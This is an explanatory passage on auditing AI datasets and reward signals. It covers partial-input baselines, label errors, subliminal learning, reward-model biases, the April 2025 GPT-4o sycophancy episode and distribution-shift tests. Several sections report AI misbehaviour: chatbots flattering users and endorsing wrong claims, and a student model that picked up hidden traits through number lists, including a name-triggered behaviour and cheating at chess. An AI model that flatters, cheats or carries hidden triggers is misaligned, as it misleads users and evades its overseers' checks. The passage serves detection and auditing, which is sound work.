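Many newer tests ask a model questions about pictures. In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) check such tests with a language model that sees only the text. They divide the questions into five parts, train the model on four with their answers, score it on the fifth, and repeat until every part has been used for scoring. On VSI-Bench, which asks about rooms shown in videos, training raised the model's score from 24.7 to 42.7 out of 100. One pattern it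 could learn was that more than half of the counting questions had the answer "2". The procedure took about 36 minutes on one specialised chip for 5,130 questions.

Comparing scores before and after training helps identify the kind of fault. On MMMU, a test of academic knowledge, training hardly changed the score, yet GPT-4o could answer 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions without the pictures, probably because it had learned the answers in earlier training. A maker would fix this fault by choosing questions that depend more on the picture. If training had raised the score, the fix would be to vary the answers.

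Such faults can make a medical product look much better than it is. *MIRAGE* (2026) reports that a small language model trained on questions and answers about chest X-rays, without the X-rays, outperformed leading AI systems and radiologists on new questions from the same test.

*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) reported better results from testing its own 522 tasks with the images removed. GPT-6 Astra passed 67 of them at least once in three attempts but only 4 in all three, so most of its successes were lucky guesses. However, this check involved no training, so it could have missed patterns that a model would learn from the answers.

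Success on a partial-input test shows that a model could use the shortcut, but not that the full model uses it. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) took examples that simple models could answer and rewrote the context so that the correct answer changed. On the 300 examples from SNLI, the full model was right 76–90% of the time for five of the six kinds of change, and 42% for the sixth. It was evidently using the context in most cases, despite the shortcut in its training data.

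A low score from a model given only part of the input can also mislead, because some shortcuts are visible only in the full input, as *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) explains. Suppose a voice-lock feature learns to tell whether two clips have the same speaker, and in its training data, clips of the same speaker always come from the same room. A model given both clips can compare the rooms instead of the voices, but a model given only one can't use this shortcut and has to guess.

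### Estimating wrong labels

When a model confidently predicts a different label from the one in the data, the label in the data may be wrong. The usual method for finding such errors, called confident learning, starts by splitting the data into parts and training on all but one, so that the model can be tested on examples it wasn't trained on. For each label, it then sets a threshold equal to the model's average confidence in that label across the examples that have it.

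Suppose a doorbell dataset has 1,000 photos labelled "courier" and 1,000 labelled "other". The model's average confidence in "courier" on the photos with that label is 85%, which is the label's threshold. A photo labelled "other" therefore counts as a probable mistake if the model is 90% confident that it shows a courier, but not if it is 80% confident. The table shows every photo on which the model's confidence passed one of the thresholds.

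| Existing label | Model confident of "courier" | Model confident of "other" |
|---|---|---|
| Courier | 720 | 30 |
| Other | 80 | 640 |

Among these photos, 4% of the "courier" labels and 11% of the "other" labels look wrong. If those rates hold for all 2,000 photos, about 151 labels (7.6%) are wrong.

A person should then check the 110 flagged photos and a random sample of the rest. Suppose the reviewer confirms 60 of the flagged mistakes and finds 2 more in a sample of 200 unflagged photos. That suggests about 19 mistakes among the 1,890 unflagged photos, for a total of 79, or 4% of all 2,000 photos. Because the sample is small, the true rate could be anywhere from roughly 3% to 6%, but the model's own estimate was too high.

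Curtis Northcutt, Anish Athalye and Jonas Mueller used this method on ten popular test sets in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021). They estimated that an average of at least 3.3% of the labels across the ten sets were wrong. Human checkers confirmed that about half of the labels the method flagged were wrong.

The other half show why a maker shouldn't delete flagged examples automatically. If few couriers in the data ride bicycles, the model may confidently misclassify a photo of a cycling courier as an ordinary visitor. Deleting the photo would make such examples even rarer. The method also misses consistent mistakes, such as the skewed ratings of job candidates described earlier, because the model learns them.

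People can disagree about a label without anyone having made a mistake. To check whether a label is wrong, a maker can ask several people to label the same example independently. If nine out of ten contradict the existing label, it is probably wrong. If they split evenly, the example may be unclear or the instructions vague. Asking the same people again a few weeks later also helps, since careless answers are more likely to change than real opinions. The maker should also compare groups of raters. If most British raters find a chatbot's reply rude and most American raters find it friendly, a single majority label would hide that difference.

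Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. If two people each label 90% of photos "other" and agree on 90% of all photos, chance alone would give 82% agreement (0.9² + 0.1²), so kappa is only (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44. Srikanth and Rudinger measured a kappa of 0.76–0.78 on their rewritten examples, which is usually considered substantial agreement.

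### Grouping errors to find unnamed subgroups

To look for subgroups that nobody thought to list, an auditor can first run the product on examples with known answers. A second model then turns each example into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar examples. An algorithm groups the examples by embedding, and the auditor inspects the groups with the most errors.

Suppose a smart speaker gets 5% of 10,000 test commands wrong overall, but 30% (60 of 200) in one group. Someone listens to that group and hears running water in most of the clips. The maker then records new commands beside a running tap. If the error rate on these is also high, "near running water" belongs on the list of conditions.

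The new recordings guard against chance findings. If the algorithm made 500 groups of 20 commands and errors were random, about eight groups would have an error rate of 20% or more. The method can't find a group whose shared feature is missing from the embedding. For example, if the embedding represents words but not accents, the algorithm won't group speakers by accent.

Sabri Eyuboglu and colleagues tested methods for finding groups that a model fails on in *Domino* (2022). They created 1,235 test cases in which they already knew the failing group. Their method found it in 36% of cases, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. A search that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that no failing group exists.

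Language models can help describe what a group has in common. Zeng and colleagues gave captions from the three image collections to GPT-4o and asked it how the collections differed. It described YFCC as full of outdoor scenes and people, and DataComp as mostly single objects on plain backgrounds. To check that the differences were real, they gave it 120 captions from each collection and asked it which collection new captions came from. It was right 52.9% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

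In 2026, Saleknia and Sabokrou identified similar themes by eye and checked them with CLIP. Between 84% and 86% of the images matched their collection's theme. But they checked only images that the sorting algorithm had already matched to the right collection, which makes the themes look more distinct than they are. An auditor can compare a product's failures with its successes in the same way, but should count how often a proposed theme occurs in all the data before accepting it.

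### Tracing a behaviour to training examples

When a product behaves strangely, its developers may want to know which training examples caused the behaviour. The most direct test is to remove the suspected examples, retrain the model and see whether the behaviour disappears. For a large model, testing every suspected example this way requires far too much computation.

Influence methods estimate the result without retraining. For any example, developers can calculate a gradient, which lists how much a small change in each weight would alter the penalty. Training on an example moves the weights against its gradient, so its effect on a particular answer is approximately

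change in penalty for the answer ≈ −η × (gradient of the answer · gradient of the example),

where η is the size of the training step and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. If the gradients point the same way, the example made the answer more likely.

In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic applied a more elaborate version of influence functions to models with up to 52 billion parameters. They found that an example's influence dropped almost to zero when they reversed the order of its key phrases. A developer who searched only for relevant words could therefore blame the wrong documents.

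These estimates are least reliable when many examples support the same behaviour, because removing any one of them changes little. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) show in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* that the cause of a behaviour can be spread across many examples. From a public dataset of human preferences between answers, they selected the examples that a model would favour if told to behave in a certain way. Training on one such selection made models sycophantic (too eager to agree with the user), although the trait was not apparent in the individual examples.

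### Subliminal learning

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can acquire another model's trait from data with no visible trace of it. They instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any output that wasn't purely numbers and trained a "student" model on the rest. The student then named owls as its favourite animal more often. Training on code or written-out reasoning also passed on traits, and in some experiments the trait was a tendency towards harmful behaviour.

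The main condition was that the teacher and student came from the same base model. A preference for owls, for example, did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the instruction to love owls shifts the teacher's internal activity in a particular direction, which slightly changes the numbers it writes. A student with the same internal structure can best imitate those numbers by learning the same shift, so it comes to favour owls too. In a different model, that shift would have a different meaning. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites evidence that the signal lies mainly in the few places where teachers with different traits would have written different numbers.

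Other researchers have reproduced the effect, but it varies widely. van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, tested three small models. Qwen named Donald Trump in 78% of its answers about politicians after training on numbers from a teacher model that favoured him, compared with 0.06% after training on ordinary numbers. The effect was weaker in Gemma and almost absent in Ministral. The student model named some animals less often after training.

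Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect occurred only with LoRA and disappeared when they updated all of a model's weights. LoRA is a common method that trains a small add-on, leaves the original weights alone and needs less computing power. The effect also depended on the standing instructions at the start of each conversation. In one experiment, a Qwen student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers when these instructions were the same as in training, and in 12.9% when the researchers removed them. This is only partly reassuring, because a product may well use the same instructions in training and after release.

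More complex behaviour can also transfer. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a student on a teacher's answers to unrelated questions, and the student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 59.8%. Another student, trained on number lists, tried to cheat at chess in 58.3% of games, up from 10.9% before training. The chess experiment gave the student the teacher's probabilities for each possible next word or number, which contain more information than the text alone. All the students were trained with LoRA.

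Data can contain evidence of a teacher model's preference even when no trace of it is visible. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to separate a panda-loving teacher's numbers from ordinary ones, but it did barely better than guessing. Hu and colleagues used a method that searches for the instruction that would best explain the data, and it named the teacher's favourite animal in 18 of 20 attempts. When they instead had GPT-5.4-mini study examples and propose instructions, it never named the animal. The search method needs access to a model's internal workings, and in these tests that same model had written the data.

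In *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) look for an unknown trait in a student model's weights. They train the same base model separately on several datasets from one teacher. Useful skills should change the weights differently each time, while a hidden trait should change them in much the same way. Exaggerating the shared change makes the trait easy to see. In the published tests, which covered only animal preferences in one small model, the model started mentioning the preferred animal in unrelated answers. The method always finds some shared change, even if there is no trait, so someone still has to interpret it.

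A maker that trains its model on text from another model should record which model wrote the text and, if possible, use one with a different base from its own. This lowers the risk of passing on the other model's traits but doesn't remove it. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that traits can pass between different models when the training questions cover a wide range of topics.

The maker also has to test the finished product, but a test can miss a trait that appears only in certain conditions. In another experiment by Dubiński and colleagues, the teacher model answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student model trained only on numbers the teacher generated answered in French to 23.5% of prompts with women's names and to none with men's names, so a test that used only men's names would have missed the trait.

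## Checking feedback and reward data in chatbots

Chatbots learn from judgements of their answers as well as from text. An audit therefore has to cover the people who gave those judgements and the scores that developers derived from them.

### From example answers to reward signals

After its first training on text, a chatbot learns from example answers and then from reward signals. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), people or existing models write the examples for ChatGPT, and the reward signals can measure whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

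People can't rate every answer a model writes in training, so developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict their ratings. Typically, raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick one. The reward model learns to give each answer a score r so that

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, examined 2,500 choices between pairs of answers, taken from a dataset used to train many public reward models. When only one of the two answers used a list, raters picked it 65.5% of the time. A reward model that learned only this preference would score answers with lists 0.64 higher in log-odds.

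Training can turn a mild preference like this into a fixed habit. Suppose half of a chatbot's drafts contain a list, the drafts are otherwise equally good, and training reinforces the highest-scoring of every four. At least one of the four contains a list 94% of the time (1 − 0.5⁴), so 94% of the reinforced answers have lists, although raters chose answers with lists only about two-thirds of the time. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves a related result, that agreement with the user increases if agreeing answers are over-represented among the high-scoring ones.

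### Who gives the ratings and what they favour

Ratings are labels, so they are a source of dataset bias if the raters' tastes differ from those of the product's users, or from what makes an answer good. Developers of public datasets collect ratings in different ways. Visitors to the Chatbot Arena website vote between two models' answers. For HH-RLHF, Anthropic asked crowdworkers to pick the more helpful answer. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports that Community Alignment has ratings from 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, whom the researchers told to rely only on their own opinions. This group is fairly broad, but it leaves out most countries, and the researchers hired everyone in it through a data-labelling platform.

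Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, looked for preferences in human feedback datasets without choosing beforehand which ones to test. A program found recurring differences between the two answers in each pair, and a language model described each difference in words. The researchers then estimated how much each difference changed an answer's chance of being preferred, after controlling for length.

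| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 points |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 points |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 points |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 points |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 points |

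A developer who combined Chatbot Arena with HH-RLHF would train a model on contradictory ratings of refusals. Many of the refusals that Arena voters rejected were correct responses to toxic requests. When Movva and colleagues reversed 1,000 of these ratings, a reward model's accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%. Random guessing would score 25%.

The raters' dislike of sustainability probably wasn't political, since 75% of them described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. The examples suggest that they disliked the topic because it was irrelevant to the question. A reward model could still learn to give lower scores to any response that mentions the environment, even when someone asks about it.

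An average can also hide a minority's preferences. Community Alignment's raters strongly preferred bullet points to paragraphs overall, but an estimated 18% of them preferred paragraphs. A chatbot trained with a single reward for everyone would give those people bullet points too.

Length has a smaller effect on ratings. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites an estimate that always preferring the longer answer would match 57.1% of Chatbot Arena choices. It also cites research showing that training greatly amplifies a slight preference for length.

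Raters are inconsistent. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their judgements after three days. They picked the same answer 73.9% of the time if they had originally found it much better, and 58.6% if slightly better. Averaging many ratings removes most of the effect of random changes of mind, but it doesn't remove a preference that the raters share.

### How far ratings favour agreement

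A common explanation for sycophancy is that raters like answers that agree with them. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Preference Data to Personalization* by having an AI grader judge how much each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid.

| Dataset | Preferred answer agreed more | Equal | Preferred answer agreed less | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
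| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 points |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 points |

Some of this preference is harmless, because a chatbot should agree with a user who is right, so wrong claims are a better test. When users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, the gap was +23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, +3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Raters do not always reward flattery, but some datasets contain a strong preference for it where it does most harm. The researchers didn't train chatbots on these ratings, so the gaps don't show how sycophantic a chatbot would become.

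The design of a reward can favour agreement even when no person has rated any answers. Some developers use an AI judge that scores answers against written criteria. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a language model to write criteria for 20 desirable values, without mentioning sycophancy. Its criteria for supportiveness rewarded answers that "validate their views". Small models trained to score well on the 20 sets of criteria agreed inappropriately with 39.9% of test messages, compared with 36.9% for models trained on criteria that favoured the opposite values. The researchers chose these 20 values because they seemed likely to cause sycophancy, and 20 randomly chosen values affected sycophancy in both directions.

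### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", it replied that the idea "has potential", as Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI saw that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring an earlier version on Monday.

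The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. In an early assessment, OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they may have made the model sycophantic. The company believed that the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift.

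Other accounts attribute more of the sycophancy to feedback. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed it to too much focus on short-term feedback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, report that OpenAI's teams found they had given too much weight to conversations users liked. But OpenAI has not reported an experiment that removed one change at a time, so the share due to the thumbs signal remains unknown.

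The data was biased because clicks favoured agreeable answers, and the reward design determined how much that bias mattered. Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs signal scores them 0.5 and 0.9. If thumbs count for 20% of the total, the frank answer scores higher, at 0.74 to 0.66. If they count for 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.72 to 0.68, even though the ratings are the same.

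Thumbs data also differ from ordinary ratings because users judge one answer at a time and only some of them click. In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) wonders who regularly clicks thumbs-up. He quotes the researcher John Schulman, who thinks sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answer. That can't be the whole explanation, because Community Alignment's raters also started their own conversations and their choices barely favoured agreement.

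OpenAI's tests before launch had mostly looked good. The small number of users who tried the new version in a trial liked it, and according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries they were more likely to come back to it daily. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy, but it had no launch test for it and hadn't explicitly asked its testers to look for it. It launched the model because of the positive user trial, and later said this was "the wrong call".

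The trial was poorly suited to finding this fault because it relied on much the same kind of approval as the new reward signal. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, preferences between answers and how much people used the model.

The rollback didn't remove the problem entirely. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the last couple of updates had made the model too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that those updates included the version OpenAI had just restored. VentureBeat reports that GPT-5, released that August, reduced the share of sycophantic responses from 14.5% to under 6%.

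### The goblins

In November 2025, users complained that OpenAI's new GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar. When the company checked the model's verbal habits, it found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. These increases didn't seem alarming, according to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026). The company investigated again a few months later, after a larger increase with GPT-5.4.

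ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and one of the options was "Nerdy". It produced only 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. Dividing each share of mentions by the matching share of responses gives

(66.7 / 2.5) ÷ (33.3 / 97.5) = 26.7 ÷ 0.342 ≈ 78.

Mentions were therefore about 78 times as frequent per response in the Nerdy personality as elsewhere. Its instructions to use playful language could explain some of this difference. To find out whether training had contributed, OpenAI compared answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that didn't. The reward for the Nerdy personality was higher for answers with these words in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited. If the words had no effect on the reward, the expected figure would be nearer half. OpenAI didn't say how many datasets it had audited or how large the differences were.

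During training, mentions of goblins and gremlins increased by nearly the same proportion in answers written without the Nerdy instructions as in answers written with them, although the reward applied only to the latter. OpenAI also found many examples containing the words in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It attributes this to a loop in which the reward made the words more common, the model's answers became fine-tuning examples, and those examples made the words even more common. GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 had, even though it never had the Nerdy personality.

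The fault began with a reward that was meant to encourage a style but also favoured particular words. The data became biased when answers containing those words entered the fine-tuning set. OpenAI withdrew the personality and the reward and filtered the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so the company had to add an instruction to Codex, its coding agent, to suppress mentions of goblins and other creatures. Unwarranted confidence could spread in the same way and would be harder to spot than mentions of goblins.

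### Comparing scores for paired answers

A maker can test a reward before using it by comparing its scores for two answers that differ in only one feature. Bharadwaj and colleagues did this for length, lists, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy. They had a language model rewrite an answer to add the feature, then rewrite the result to remove it. Comparing the two rewrites is fairer than comparing a rewrite with the original, because rewriting can change other things, such as spelling or tone. For each feature, they also asked three people to choose between the answers in each of 100 pairs.

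The human choices are needed because a strong preference isn't always a fault. The reward models favoured lists in 89.5% of pairs, but people usually did too, and the models disagreed with the human majority only about 15% of the time. They disagreed more than half the time for jargon and vagueness, and disagreement averaged 39.4% across all five features. Some disagreement is unavoidable with only three people per pair. With 100 pairs, the measured preference of a single reward model has a margin of error of up to about 10 points, so a maker needs more pairs to detect a slight bias.

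Auditors can also test for sycophancy by keeping the answers the same and changing what the user says. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) took questions that a reward model had judged correctly and added a suggested answer from the user. The table shows how often each reward model then favoured the user's suggestion.

| Reward model | User suggests a wrong answer | User suggests the right answer |
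|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 63% | 60% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |

A maker who tested only correct suggestions would have chosen the AllenAI model, even though it also favoured more than half of the wrong ones. All five reward models scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated confidently than when it was stated with uncertainty. These are public reward models, and those used for commercial chatbots may do better or worse.

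Pairs should test for a bias in both directions. Fein and colleagues found that the older model favoured long answers. The developers of several newer models had tried to remove that preference, and those models penalised correct answers for being long. *Reward Bias Substitution* warns that reducing one bias can lead a model to exploit another during training, so the maker should rerun every set of pairs after changing the reward.

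The results also need splitting by topic. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) found that reward models matched human preferences 4 percentage points less often for texts in African American English than for equivalent texts in mainstream English. But in *The Dialect Tax* (2026), every reward model tested favoured one dialect on some topics and the other dialect on others. An average over all topics could be close to zero and hide both preferences.

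### Searching reused outputs for growing habits

Paired tests cover only the features someone has thought of, which would not have included goblins. Makers also need to search for unexpected habits, especially in model-written answers they plan to reuse as training data.

Counting words is an easy way to start. The maker can compare how often each word or phrase appears in answers from successive versions, and in high-scoring and low-scoring answers to the same prompts. Some differences will be due to chance, so the maker should look at the largest increases and confirm them on new answers. Someone also has to read examples to see whether the words fit the context. OpenAI's search identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as further tics, but found that most mentions of frogs were appropriate.

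Word counts miss habits that have no fixed wording, such as praising the user before answering. Movva and colleagues' method can find some of these, but when predicting raters' choices, its features achieved only about two-thirds of a reward model's improvement over guessing. *RewardExplainer* (2026) describes an automated search that needed only 50 scored pairs of answers to suggest six possible biases in a reward model, including one toward prestigious-sounding language. The maker can then turn each suggestion into a paired test.

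### Splitting usage by setting

A habit confined to one setting can be hard to spot in the overall figures. Suppose a phrase appears in one in 1,000 responses from every personality, then becomes ten times as common in a personality that produces 2.5% of responses. Its overall frequency rises by only 22.5%, which the chatbot's maker could easily mistake for a change in what people are asking about. Separate counts for each personality, language and memory setting would show the tenfold rise.

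Different settings can also attract different users. People who choose a nerdy personality may ask more about fantasy games, which would lead the chatbot to mention goblins more often even if nothing went wrong in training. The maker should therefore run the same prompts in every setting, and deployment simulation can supply realistic ones.

Memory needs this kind of check. After the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI said that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, but that it had no evidence of a general effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later tested 14 models on messages designed to invite agreement, with and without a short profile of the user just before the message. The profile raised the rate of inappropriate agreement in every model, by an average of 7 points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference.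 The profiles were synthetic, so the increase in real use could be smaller or larger. A launch test with memory switched off would miss it.

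## Testing performance under changed conditions

A held-out test set has the same bias as the training data, because both come from the same collection. To learn how a product will perform under other conditions, its maker has to decide how the test data should differ from that collection and test the product on data that differ in those ways.

### Kinds of test

| Test | Example for a smart speaker | What it can show | Main weakness |
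|---|---|---|---|
| New data, collected the same way | New volunteers follow the original instructions | Whether the score depended on the particular test examples | The new data can repeat the old bias |
| Data from another place or time | Recordings from another country, or from a year later | How far performance falls in one real change | Many things change at once, so the cause is unclear |
| Artificial noise or blur | Kitchen noise added to existing recordings at set volumes | How quickly performance falls as one condition worsens | Added noise may not resemble real noise |
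| Pairs that differ in one feature | The same command with the television on and off | Whether that feature causes errors | Covers only features that someone thought of |
| Worst-group accuracy | A separate result for each accent | Which users get the worst service | Needs enough examples from every group |

Owotogbe and colleagues stress that evidence about one kind of change does not establish robustness to another. A claim of robustness therefore has to specify the condition and the result that counts as a pass. For example, a tester can check whether a smart speaker gets at least 90% of commands right with a television playing at a stated volume two metres away, but not whether it "works in noisy homes".

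A maker that can't collect new data can sometimes reweight its existing test data. Suppose 10% of 1,000 test recordings are noisy, but half of customers' commands will be. Each noisy recording then counts five times (0.5 ÷ 0.1) and each quiet one about 0.56 times (0.5 ÷ 0.9). Because 100 recordings now determine half of the performance estimate, it is only about as precise as one from 360 recordings, half of them noisy.

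Ulichney and Coston extend this method to data in which past decisions determined whose outcomes were recorded, as with the loan applicants described earlier. On hospital records, their estimates were closer to the true error than those from methods that corrected for only one of the two problems. However, weighting cannot make up for a condition that never appears in the data.

### ImageNet-V2, ObjectNet and WILDS

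Researchers developed many of these tests on image models. ImageNet-V2 is a new test set for ImageNet, built by closely following the original procedure. Small remaining differences still lowered models' scores substantially, so even a careful repeat of the same collection process can give a different result.

For ObjectNet, released in 2019, people deliberately photographed household objects at home in unusual positions, from different angles and against different backgrounds. Classifiers' scores fell much further on these pictures than on ImageNet-V2. The pictures were closer to what a phone camera captures, since people don't arrange their belongings to make them easy to classify.

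WILDS (2021) collected ten datasets in which the training and test data differ in ways that occur in practice. In one, models train on satellite images from 2002 to 2013 and are tested on images from 2016 to 2018, and the score is their accuracy in the region where they do worst. Another tests wildlife recognition on photos from cameras at new locations. A third tests tumour detection in tissue samples from a hospital that supplied no training data. According to *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026), WILDS showed that large performance gaps remain under natural changes even for methods that do very well on artificial ones. For example, a smart speaker that works well with digitally added noise may still fail in a real kitchen.

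### Accuracy on the line

These tests also produced a reassuring result. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models and compared each one's accuracy on familiar data with its accuracy after a shift. For many of the shifts, the models fell almost exactly on a line,

Φ⁻¹(accuracy on shifted data) ≈ a × Φ⁻¹(accuracy on familiar data) + b,

where a and b are constants for a given shift. The function Φ⁻¹, called the probit, stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so that going from 98% to 99% counts for more than going from 50% to 51%. Researchers call this pattern accuracy on the line.

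Models can follow the line and still lose accuracy under changed conditions. Suppose a = 1, and a model with 90% accuracy on familiar photos gets 80% on photos from a new country. A model with 95% accuracy on the familiar photos should then get about 89% on the new ones. Both models do worse on the new photos, but the second is still more accurate than the first.

The fit was often very close. R² was 0.996 (1 is a perfect fit) for 219 ImageNet models tested on ImageNet-V2, and 0.984 for 162 models tested on the satellite images. Training on more of the same data, or for longer, moved models along the line but not above it. The fit was looser on the wildlife photos, with an R² of 0.88 for models first trained on ImageNet and 0.54 for models trained from scratch.

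If a higher score on a held-out test always meant better performance under new conditions, developers could choose a model by its test score alone. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) offers related evidence for this pattern. It compared ordinary training with a range of methods designed for changed conditions, using seven datasets and the same rules for each method. Ordinary training performed as well as the specialised methods when it was done carefully.

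Miller and colleagues also found exceptions. Models with 95% accuracy on tumour samples from familiar hospitals scored between about 50%, which is no better than guessing, and 95% on samples from a new hospital. The hospitals differed mainly in how they stained and photographed the tissue. Held-out accuracy would have given a maker almost no help in choosing which of these models to use at the new hospital.

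### When a changed test still misses a shortcut

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that many popular tests give reassuring results because the shortcuts that models learned in training still work after the shift. A model that relies on these shortcuts keeps its advantage, so the test can't reveal the fault it is meant to detect.

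For example, in the doorbell camera described earlier, one model checks only for a delivery van, and the other checks only for uniforms and parcels.

| Test footage | Van model | Uniform model |
|---|---|---|
| Same street as the training footage | 95% | 90% |
| New street where the van cue is right 92% of the time | 92% | 90% |
| Street with a van parked outside half the time | 50% | 90% |
| Street where most couriers walk and residents own vans | 10% | 90% |

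On the street where the van cue is right 92% of the time, the van model does worse on the new footage than it did before, but it still scores highest. A maker that tested only on this street would pick the wrong model and believe it had checked for robustness. The test exposes the shortcut only where the van cue is right less than 90% of the time, because the features the model should use are right 90% of the time.

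Real networks mix cues, so the threshold is harder to calculate, but the condition has the same form. A related paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, states that the misleading cue in the test data must either point the opposite way or carry sufficiently less information about the answer. Where this condition holds, accuracy on the line disappears. Salaudeen and colleagues checked leading datasets and found that most still showed accuracy on the line, which suggests that those datasets are unsuitable for detecting shortcuts.

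In Colored MNIST, a set of coloured handwritten digits, colour usually matches the correct label in two groups of images and the wrong label in a third. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) reports that the training methods it compared had high accuracy on the first two groups but did badly on the third. Adding training images in which colour was a somewhat weaker cue left a large accuracy gap, while adding images with the colours reversed nearly closed it.

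Reversals are harder to arrange in real data. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model that learned to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays partly from chest tubes, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. X-rays from a second hospital would not reveal this reliance on tubes if its patients had them too. The test needs X-rays taken before treatment. Salaudeen and colleagues suggest looking for events that break a usual association, such as a pandemic. For face unlock, photos from 2020 would show whether a model trained mostly on bare faces could still recognise people wearing masks.

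Average scores can hide the problem even when the dataset contains it. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched standard test sets for subsets on which models with higher accuracy on familiar data did worse. The table gives the largest subset with a correlation of −0.3 or below between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on the subset.

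| Dataset | What changed | Largest such subset |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | Hospital system | 77% |
| Toxic comments | Groups of people mentioned | 47% |
| Tumour samples, one hospital | Hospital | 41% |
| Wildlife photos | Camera location | 25% |
| Pictures of objects | Sketches instead of photos, paintings and cartoons | 6% |

A search like this could find small subsets by luck. To guard against that, the researchers used one set of models to choose the examples and another to measure the correlation. Random subsets of the same size kept the usual positive correlation, so luck probably doesn't explain the large subsets.

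It is less clear what the examples in a subset have in common. The subset of wildlife photos included partly hidden bobcats and infrared shots, which a maker could use as a separate test. In the chest X-rays, a label for conditions of the lung lining applied to 68% of the subset and 61% of all the images, a difference too small to define a group.

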